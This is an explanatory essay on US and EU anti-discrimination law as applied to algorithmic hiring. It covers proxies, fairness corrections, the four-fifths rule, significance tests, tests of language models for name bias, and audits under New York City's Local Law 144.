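Removing proxies one by one often makes predictions less accurate too. *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (Harned and Wallach, 2020) describes a system that the company Evolv built for Xerox to predict how long new employees would stay. One of its best predictors was the distance from home to work, which also carried information about race, and Xerox had it withheld. The paper compares this with orchestras that held auditions behind a screen, then laid carpet because the judges could hear the players' shoes. The sound of shoes has nothing to do with musicianship, so the orchestras lost no useful information by hiding it, whereas Xerox gave up information that helped predict who would stay.

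Leaving race or sex out of the data altogether also makes it harder to check for bias, because nobody can compare the groups. It can even widen gaps between groups. Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), cites work by Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess in which excluding characteristics such as race from mortgage data increased the price differences between groups.

Regulators have made the manager's mistake too. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close proxies. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) objected that leaving out these inputs does not show that a model has no causal connection with a disparity. The department dropped the algorithm provision from its final rule.

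### When using a proxy is disparate treatment

A model that relies on proxies may still be lawful, depending largely on how the proxies entered the model and how closely they match the protected characteristic.

**A proxy chosen to discriminate.** An employer that rejects certain postcodes to keep out black people commits disparate treatment, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. Harned and Wallach quote the legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, who regard inferring race from a postcode as the same act as using race, done in two steps. The result is the same in European law. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district, the Court of Justice said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnic origin.

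In the hiring example, the training process most likely found the proxy unprompted. Under American law, disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive, and nobody at the employer had one, so a lawyer would normally argue disparate impact instead. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about correlated criteria in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), where a company had dismissed a 62-year-old shortly before his pension rights vested. Pension status is correlated with age, but the Court held that a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age.

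Scholars disagree about how well motive applies to a model. Xiang and Raji argue that intent is a human quality, so it is unclear whether disparate treatment applies to the non-human parts of a system. Harned and Wallach reply that the law does not require ill will, and that a model with race as an input would be direct evidence against the employer. They accept that the plaintiff needs circumstantial evidence if the model uses only proxies. An employer that discovered its model marked down women's colleges, and kept the model because of that effect, would have a motive. Keeping the model in spite of the effect would not by itself establish one, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979).

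In Europe, direct discrimination does not require a discriminatory motive, as *James v Eastleigh* showed, but the criterion must be linked closely enough to the protected characteristic. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a borrower for extra identification because he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court of Justice found no direct discrimination by ethnic origin, since country of birth does not by itself determine ethnicity. Most European writers have therefore treated the use of proxies that a model finds on its own as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue instead that some models in effect apply a criterion that cannot be separated from the characteristic, and that courts should find direct discrimination in those cases.

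**An input that almost coincides with the characteristic.** A US court can infer a motive from a close match. In a 1993 case, Justice Scalia wrote that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". But the match is only evidence, which an employer could rebut by showing how the input got into the model. European courts can treat the match as decisive. The pension age in *James* divided 60-to-64-year-olds exactly by sex. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason.

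By that reasoning, a penalty for attending a women's college looks like direct discrimination, even though most women never attended one. Men also take career breaks, so a claimant penalized for one would probably have to argue indirect discrimination. The manager's conclusion is therefore weaker in Europe than in the United States, where he would often be right about disparate treatment but for the wrong reason. The lack of a discriminatory motive protects the employer there, and a list of inputs cannot prove that the motive was absent.

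### Where each correction uses sex

Once engineers find a gap between groups, they can try to reduce it. Most methods need data on the characteristic the engineers left out, and different methods use that data at different points.

| Correction | What the engineers do | When they use sex | Must the employer know each new applicant's sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | Set one pass mark for men and another for women | When deciding on applicants | Yes |
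| Reweighted data | Make some past cases count for more | Before training | No |
| Fairness penalty | Penalise the algorithm for differences between groups | During training | No |
| Choosing among finished models | Compare group results and keep the preferred model | After training, before use | No |

Reweighting can remove the association between sex and the label. Suppose the training files have the same proportions as the test group, with 40% of men, 30% of women and 35% of people overall labelled "qualified". Engineers could count each qualified woman as 1.17 people, each unqualified woman as 0.93, each qualified man as 0.875 and each unqualified man as 1.08. The algorithm would then learn from data in which 35% of each group is labelled "qualified".

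With a fairness penalty, the algorithm minimises a sum instead of the prediction error alone:

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

The engineers choose λ, the weight of the penalty. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it narrows the gap but increases errors. The algorithm uses sex to calculate the gap during training, but the finished model uses only the other inputs.

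### Separate cut-offs in the hiring example

The screen passes 300 of 1,000 men and 230 of 1,000 women, or 26.5% of all applicants. The employer could raise the men's cut-off and lower the women's until 26.5% of each group passed. It would still interview 530 people, but 265 of each sex, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.77 to 1.

But 35 men who would have passed now fail, even though their scores would be high enough for a woman. Each can use the employer's own rule to prove that he would have had an interview if he had been female. In reducing its exposure to a disparate-impact claim by women, the employer has given these men a disparate-treatment claim under Title VII, which protects men and women equally.

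Congress has also banned this method specifically. In the 1980s, public employment offices reported applicants' results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. A 1991 provision, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not define a test, so the employer might argue that a model reading work histories isn't one, but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

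Physical tests for women and men are a partial exception. An article in the Columbia Law Review describes how police forces and other employers often set different raw-score cut-offs by sex so that similar shares of men and women pass. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted different push-up standards for male and female FBI trainees, reasoning that the standards reflected physical differences and required equal effort. Nothing comparable would justify different cut-offs for evaluating someone's education and work history.

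The 1991 ban covers only employment. A lender that set separate cut-offs by sex would instead face the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's general ban on disparate treatment.

European law allows some positive action, but probably not this kind of correction. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Britain's Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if she is as qualified as her rival and the employer has no general policy of preferring such candidates.

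### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

Engineers might instead discard the model and start again. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) examined a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city could not have considered any black candidate for the posts then vacant. Its civil service board split two to two on whether to certify the results, so the results were not certified and nobody was promoted. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued.

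The city argued that it had acted to avoid disparate-impact liability. Lower courts saw no discrimination, because the city had treated everyone's results alike. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well. That is disparate treatment unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

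The gap in pass rates did not provide that basis. The impact ratio for black lieutenant candidates was about 0.54, far below the 0.77 in the hiring example, but the Court treated this as only the first step of a claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. The Court found neither. A consultant had based the exams on careful analyses of both jobs, and the city had not asked for the technical report on their validity.

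Two of the alternatives that New Haven suggested resemble things an engineer might try. The city had weighted the written exam at 60% and the oral exam at 40%. Changing the weights to 30% and 70% would have put two black candidates in contention for lieutenant and one for captain. The Court replied that nobody had shown the new weights to be equally valid, and that the change could well have broken the 1991 ban. New Haven also proposed "banding", which treats close scores as ties. The Court held that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, *would* have broken the ban.

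Timing therefore matters under *Ricci*. The Court said that Title VII lets employers consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. The firefighters had studied for months under announced rules, and the city changed course once it knew who would win. The hiring team's position would be close to New Haven's if it scored 2,000 real applicants, saw the gap and swapped models before sending invitations. It would have a much better argument for changing the model for a future round. Xiang and Raji report that some computer scientists read *Ricci* as a possible bar on correcting a model after the fact, while some legal scholars limit it to cases where people have invested heavily in a particular test.

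### *Ames* and claims by majority groups

Men who object to a correction now have less to prove at the start of a case in some courts. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer had denied her a promotion and later demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lesbian woman got the promotion. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states required plaintiffs from a majority group to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) records that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

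*Ames* changed what such plaintiffs have to prove, but it did not make any previously lawful correction unlawful. The 35 men in the hiring example would hardly need *Ames*, because separate cut-offs are direct evidence of different treatment. The ruling would help more in a challenge to reweighting or a fairness penalty, where a rejected man might have only circumstantial evidence.

### The dispute over group data in training

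Reweighting and fairness penalties use the sex of past applicants during training, but the finished model does not use sex to score new applicants. A man and a woman with identical inputs get identical scores. A rejected man therefore cannot argue that he would have passed as a woman, but he can argue that the engineers used the sex of past applicants to adjust the model and that he would have passed without that adjustment.

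Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably regard such techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". Their main concern is the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds government bodies. The Supreme Court had rejected giving race a fixed numerical weight in university admissions, even for a benign purpose, and algorithms work with numerical weights. The Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard has strengthened this concern, although it did not interpret Title VII. Jason Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, asks whether an employer may use race in a promotion model to counteract a disparity that a blind model would produce. As Kim describes Bent's position, any race-aware model is at first sight discriminatory, and the employer must then justify it under the cases on voluntary affirmative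 action.

Kim thinks a court should instead start by asking whether the employer took an adverse action against somebody because of race, and require a justification only if it did. For example, employers may already use information about race to recruit from a wider range of applicants. She argues that repairing poor data or redefining what a model predicts removes an unfair obstacle without favoring anyone. She adds that building a model involves so many choices that no single correct version exists, so a man rejected by a corrected model was never entitled to the results of an uncorrected one.

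This last argument is persuasive for a team that considers fairness from the beginning. It is weaker if a team first trains an ordinary model, records that it passes 300 men and 230 women, and trains a second version to close the gap. The first version is then the baseline that Kim says does not exist, and the team has the names of the men who would have passed.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) also argues that the law restricts designers less than many of them assume. It distinguishes between setting different thresholds for each group and using different "tracks" within an algorithm, where group membership affects how the model uses other information. Suppose career breaks predict weak performance among men but not among women. A model with separate tracks would count a break only against men, which could make it more accurate for both sexes. But it would need each applicant's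 sex as an input, and a man rejected for a career break could say that a woman with the same file would have passed. Under Title VII, that makes separate tracks much riskier than a correction confined to training.

Harned and Wallach defend corrections made only during training by comparing them with audits. Large employers already report the race and sex of their staff to the EEOC, and universities collect such data to check their admissions. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike an audit, which measures a process, a fairness penalty changes who gets through it.

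King and Wang, lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, rely on *Ricci* instead in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (2023). If women make up 30% of an employer's staff, their proposal lets the algorithm consider only models whose selections from the training data are at least 30% women. They argue that this rule is not a quota, because it doesn't guarantee that share when the model is used on later applicants. The employer also finishes the model before anybody applies, so no applicant has relied on an earlier one. They still want strong evidence that the new model is both valid and less discriminatory than the old one.

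In his separate opinion in *Ricci*, on which the Justice Department relied in June 2026, Justice Scalia asked whether an employer that avoided a quota but deliberately designed its hiring practices to reach the same result would be discriminating. He answered, "Surely he would." The majority's passage on test design supports the opposite view, though it refers to a fair opportunity for everyone and does not mention minimum shares. *Ricci* therefore gives a fairness penalty some support, but not a safe harbour. Choosing among finished models that predict performance equally well has more support, because the employer can defend its choice without claiming that any group deserved extra credit.

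### The finding on predictive bias

Personnel psychologists raise a different problem. They call a score biased if the same score goes with different average job performance in different groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, prove that fairness penalties almost always create this predictive bias in flexible, non-linear models, even if every input is free of it. The best possible compromise between expected performance and a minimum impact ratio ranks applicants by:

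score = expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the protected group

A model trained with a fairness penalty but without race as an input builds a proxy for race by estimating its probability from the other inputs. This does not happen if the ordinary model already meets the fairness target, so that λ is zero, or if the inputs contain no information about group membership.

The same arithmetic can hurt members of the group it is meant to help. Suppose two women apply to the hypothetical employer. Anna has a 70% chance of being qualified, but her file looks like a man's, and the model estimates a 20% probability that she is a woman. Beth has a 66% chance of being qualified, and the model estimates an 80% probability that she is a woman. With a cut-off of 0.68 and no penalty, only Anna passes. With λ at 0.2, Anna scores 0.74 and Beth 0.82. Everyone's score has risen, so the employer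 has to raise the cut-off to interview the same number of people. If the new cut-off is 0.75, Beth passes and Anna fails.

Zhang and colleagues found both effects in simulations of white and black applicants. Predictive bias was statistically significant in about 90% of 4,320 runs, usually because the scores overestimated the later performance of black applicants. In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.48 to 0.37. When the required ratio was 0.7 or more, the constrained model rejected over 20% of the minority candidates whom an ordinary model would have selected. Test results from a Fortune 500 company also showed predictive bias, but less of it.

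The proof does not make fairness penalties unlawful. Title VII does not mention predictive bias, and the proof measures bias by comparing scores with *recorded* performance. If managers underrate women, a score that appears to overestimate women's performance may be closer to their actual performance. But a rejected man could use the formula to argue that the model infers sex and then favors women, doing in two steps what a model given each applicant's sex could do in one. If the penalty greatly weakened the correlation between scores and performance, the model would also be harder to defend as job-related.

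Reweighting by duplication seems milder but achieves less. In a second study in the same article, Louis Hickman and others used data on 2,501 applicants for service jobs, where non-white applicants had passed the first screening at 0.72 times the white rate. They added copies of successful minority applicants, or synthetic ones, to the training data, and trained and tested 9,702 models on different versions. Removing the disparity from the training data only slightly reduced the disparity in the models' decisions, and it also slightly reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues advise employers to examine each input before training rather than use every available one and rely on a penalty to correct the result.

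## Fairness metrics and proof of disparate impact

A disparate-impact claim begins by comparing the pass rates of all applicants in each group. For example, a hiring screen may pass 60% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, but 30% of all men and 23% of all women who apply. A manager might take the equal rates among qualified applicants as proof that the screen has no disparate impact, but a rejected woman who sued would start from the overall rates.

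### Three fairness metrics

Engineers have many fairness metrics to choose from. Three common ones compare selection rates, error rates and the reliability of the scores.

| Metric | Condition | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | P(pass given man) = P(pass given woman) | 30% and 23% |
| Equal true positive rates | P(pass given qualified man) = P(pass given qualified woman) | 60% and 60% |
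| Calibration by group | P(qualified given man with score s) = P(qualified given woman with score s) = s, for every s | Unknown without the scores |

Selection-rate parity compares the rates at which groups pass, without using the labels. The screen's impact ratio is 0.77, and parity would be 1. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who pass. Calibration by group requires the scores to match the actual rates of qualification among men and women separately. The pass-or-fail results are only weak evidence of calibration. Among those who passed, 80% of the men (240 of 300) and 78% of the women (180 of 230) were qualified.

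A model can satisfy one metric and fail another because a group's selection rate depends on how many of its members carry the label "qualified":

selection rate = true positive rate × share qualified + false positive rate × share unqualified

Men: 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.30

Women: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.70 ≈ 0.23

If 40% of women had the label, as 40% of men did, about 28% of women would have passed with their error rates unchanged. The difference in labeling therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 7 percentage points between the groups, and the lower false positive rate for women accounts for the rest.

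Equalizing one metric can make another unequal. Suppose the engineers raised the women's false positive rate to the men's 10% by passing 20 more unqualified women. Both error rates would then match and the impact ratio would rise to 0.83, but only 72% of the women who passed would be qualified, against 80% of the men. Researchers have proved that when the share of qualified people differs between groups, no imperfect model can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal true and false positive rates.

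Equal true positive rates could help the employer later, when it has to justify the screen. They do not show that the screen passes men and women at similar rates, which is the first issue in a disparate impact claim. They are also calculated as if the labels were correct, although the people who assigned the labels may have underrated women.

### What a claimant has to prove

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said that a disparate-impact plaintiff must first show that a test selects people in a pattern "significantly different" from that of the pool of applicants. Scherer, King and Mrkonich point out in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that the Court did not explain whether it meant "significantly" in the statistical sense, and judges have disagreed about this since.

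The rejected woman must also name the practice that caused the difference, which in the example would be the screen with its cut-off. Title VII lets her challenge a whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis, which may help her against a model that blends hundreds of inputs. The employer cannot defend the screen by showing that it hired equal numbers of men and women in the end, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that wrongly removed people at an earlier stage.

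The plaintiff also needs the right applicant pool. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) gives the example of women who challenge the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn. Their lawyers could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn, where the firefighters serve, or of the whole city, from which the fire department recruits. Some real claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

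Actual applicants are usually the natural pool for assessing a screening model, but an employer's recruiting can distort that pool. Suppose the hypothetical employer advertises more widely and attracts another 500 women, of whom 50 pass. The number of women who pass rises from 230 to 280, but their selection rate falls to 18.7% and the impact ratio to 0.62. An employer that discouraged women with little chance of passing from applying would improve its ratio. Some software has no obvious pool. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications, and each choice gives a different ratio.

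The claimant must then show that the practice caused the disparity. With an automatic screen, part of this is easy because the score leads directly to the rejection. It is harder to establish whether differences between the applicants explain the disparity. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that plaintiffs and investigators often add a regression to the raw comparison. A regression estimates the gap that remains between men and women who are alike in chosen respects, such as experience. New York's financial regulator used one in 2021 when it investigated complaints that the Apple Card's lender discriminated against women, and it found no unlawful discrimination.

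The choice of controls can decide the result. If an expert in the hiring example controls for the label "qualified", the gap disappears among qualified applicants and shrinks to 3 points among the others. That comparison is fair if the labels are sound. But if the woman claims that the employer labelled women too harshly, the regression has removed the effect she is complaining about.

### When the statistical tests disagree

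Courts have generally preferred tests of statistical significance to the four-fifths rule. These tests show whether a gap is larger than chance would normally produce. A common version divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups of that size:

standard errors = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. In the hiring example, p is 0.265 and the standard error is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.07 is about 3.5 standard errors. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would appear about four times in 10,000. "Chance" here refers to which people happened to apply, because a fixed model always gives the same results for the same applications.

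In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would be suspect. These standard deviations are the standard errors in the formula. Later courts have more often used a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 5% significance level used by social scientists. This threshold and the four-fifths rule give the same result in the hiring example, but they can easily conflict.

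| Passed in each group | Impact ratio | Standard errors | Four-fifths rule | 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 and 230 of 1,000 | 0.77 | 3.5 | Flags it | Flags it |
| 10 of 20 and 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 | Flags it | Does not |
| 30,000 of 100,000 and 29,000 of 100,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 | Does not | Flags it |

In the smallest case, one more successful applicant in the second group would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80, and the four-fifths rule would no longer have flagged it. In the largest case, the second group's pass rate is only 1 percentage point below the first's. Scherer and colleagues worry that an employer with enough data can fail a significance test over such a trivial difference, and they would replace fixed statistical thresholds with a flexible test of reasonableness. But at the first group's rate, 1,000 more people in the second group would have passed,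 compared with two in the smallest case. Whether the 1-point gap is trivial therefore depends partly on whether the judge considers the difference in rates or the number of people affected.

Some courts therefore also require practical significance, meaning a gap large enough to matter. Courts disagree about whether to require it and how to measure it, so Chien and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that courts generally do require it. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), black police officers challenged a drug test on hair samples that more than 98% of them had passed. White officers passed at a slightly higher rate, so the impact ratio was close to 1. The federal appeals court for New England declined to add a practical test. Because the difference was statistically significant, it found enough evidence of disparate impact to go on to the employer's justification. Scherer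 and colleagues also cite *Ricci*, where the Supreme Court described this first step as a showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". But the Court was explaining how little that step proves, and did not have to decide whether small gaps count.

Even accepted significance tests can give different results in the same dispute. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's expert used a chi-squared test and found one.

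Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so the four-fifths rule flags only the first firm. Yet hiring black applicants at the white rate would add 0.5% of black applicants at the first firm and 17% at the second. The ratio also changes if it compares rejections instead of passes. The hiring screen passes 30% of men and 23% of women, a ratio of 0.77, but it rejects 70% of men and 77% of women, a ratio of 0.91.

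### How a rule of thumb became "disparate impact"

Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to guidance that California's employment regulator issued in 1972. Dan Biddle, a specialist in employment testing, later described the 80% figure as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Significance tests were then too laborious to expect of the regulator's staff, so the rule gave them a quick way to set aside minor cases. Federal agencies also needed a way to choose among cases. By 1978 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year.

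The federal version of the four-fifths rule appeared in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC is now moving to rescind. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. In the agencies' own example, an employer hires 60% of white, 51% of black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 of the white rate, so only the last falls below four-fifths and suggests adverse impact. The agencies added that smaller gaps could count if they were statistically and practically significant, and that larger gaps might not count if they were based on small numbers. Scherer and colleagues complain that these exceptions hedge the rule "to the point of meaninglessness". The agencies called it a rule of thumb and said it was not a legal definition.

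In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula. Under their definition, a data set "has disparate impact" if

P(yes given minority group) ÷ P(yes given majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen object that this formula gives one early screening test the name of a whole legal doctrine. It leaves out the choice of pool, causation, business necessity and alternatives. It also uses the majority as the comparison group, whereas the rule it came from uses the group with the highest selection rate, which is not always the majority. The formula flags a ratio of exactly 0.8, which the agencies' example did not.

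Software then spread the formula. Watkins and Chen examined seven fairness tools in 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The open-source tools among them had been downloaded more than 600,000 times. Audit-AI's documentation called the ratio a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC. Aequitas applied the same limits to differences in error rates, a use the agencies had never proposed. Some vendors offered the threshold to lenders, although the federal lending rules did not mention it.

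Watkins and Chen concede that Feldman and colleagues chose 0.8 only for convenience of notation, and that it is hard to prove that the Feldman paper caused the toolmakers' mistakes. Their main point still holds, because a user who sees "disparate impact: pass" on a screen can hardly tell that it is not a legal finding. The label would mislead even more in Europe, because courts there judge discrimination in the context of each case, as Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) stress in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*.

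Chien and colleagues cite Watkins and Chen's criticism but show the same confusion in that passage, writing that the Supreme Court endorsed the four-fifths rule in *Griggs*. The Court decided *Griggs* in March 1971, the year before California's guidance and seven years before the federal Guidelines. It did defer to earlier EEOC guidelines, which may explain the error, but those concerned whether tests were related to the job, and the Court set no numerical threshold. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor's lead opinion noted technical criticisms of the four-fifths rule and treated it as no more than a rule of thumb.

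### The rule as a design target

Courts use a selection ratio to assess how a practice affected real applicants, while developers often use it to decide what to build. Raghavan and Kim describe a routine in which developers train a model, compare selection rates, remove inputs that contribute to a gap and retrain until the model passes. Some algorithms do this automatically by searching for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8.

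The hiring team could easily reach that target by passing ten more women, chosen by lot, which would raise the women's rate to 24% and the ratio to 0.80. The gap would still be about 3.0 standard errors, and a court could still treat it as evidence of disparate impact. The team would still not know why the model scores women lower. Selection-rate parity does not depend on whether a model predicts anything. Choosing all 530 people by lot would remove the expected gap, but only about 186 of them would be qualified, compared with 420 under the model.

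Developers can also satisfy the rule at one cut-off while one group's scores remain generally lower. If recruiters later interview people in order of score, that group is still at a disadvantage, which the selection rate at the first stage does not show.

The choice of test data matters just as much. Suppose the hiring team adds the files of 100 qualified women to its test set, and the model selects 60 of them. The women's selection rate rises to 26.4% and the ratio to 0.88, although the model has not changed. Raghavan and Kim warn that firms may do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, because a developer has to guess who will apply. A model that passes a parity test in New York may fail it in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A vendor therefore cannot certify that a model is free of disparate impact beyond the particular set of people it was tested on.

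Raghavan and Kim recommend that audits before launch also report overall accuracy, as well as accuracy and calibration for each group. Developers can measure these metrics at that stage because they have labels for everyone in their data. Once the model is in use, nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Tests of general-purpose language models

Some employers now give résumés to a general-purpose language model instead of training their own. Researchers can test such a model without any employer's records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but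 one had a name common among black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it selected only the applicant with the white-sounding name 953 times and only the applicant with the black-sounding name 443 times. A large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. In a similar test comparing men and women on 13 models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while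 ten of the other twelve favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The design isolates the effect of a name well, so the results are good evidence that models differ and that bias can run in either direction. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer could not defend a biased model by showing that it favours black-sounding or female names. Even models from the same company differed. Meta's small Llama model had the 3.01-point gap, while a larger one had a gap of only 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant.

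However, the paired-résumé design leaves out the differences between applicants that matter most to a disparate-impact claim. Real men and women differ in their colleges, career breaks and past jobs, and a screen can disadvantage women through any of these. A model could ignore names completely and still pass 30% of an employer's male applicants and 23% of its female applicants. The paired test bears more directly on disparate treatment, because only the name differs between the paired résumés.

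The same gap in points can also produce different impact ratios. A 2.12-point gap would mean a ratio of 0.93 if a model passed 30% of people with white-sounding names, but 0.58 if it passed only 5%. Gao and colleagues used the same short instructions for every model, but an employer would write its own, describe its own job and perhaps let a recruiter overrule the model. The employer would have to test that whole process on its own applicants.

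### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It also does not require figures for age or disability.

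For tools that score applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. This may have little to do with how an employer uses the tool. The hypothetical employer passes only the top 26.5% of applicants, and men and women could score above the median at the same rate but pass at different rates.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the auditor combines the hypothetical employer's 2,000 applicants with 10,000 men and 10,000 women from a larger employer that passes 30% of each group. The pooled rates are 30% for men and 29.4% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.98 and a gap of about one standard error, so neither test would flag the smaller employer's disparity. The smaller employer could publish that audit, but a woman it rejected could still sue over its own ratio of 0.77.

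Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants and 16% used test data, which the law allows if there are too few real records. One audit used scores from a random-number function, which would produce similar results for every group whatever the tool did.

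At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The figures differ partly because each audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8. Wright's team also found only 13 audit reports.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so when no audit is published, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no covered tool or is ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The small number of published audits therefore does not prove that most employers break the law. The evidence of missed deadlines is firmer. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

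Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

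### Missing and estimated race data

Most of the New York audits had another gap. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. If x people are missing, that group's selection rate must lie between two limits:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

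Suppose the hiring employer had another 100 applicants who did not give their sex. If all were women and none passed, the women's rate would be 230 of 1,100, or 20.9%. If all were women and all passed, it would be 330 of 1,100, or 30%. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.00. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the people with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

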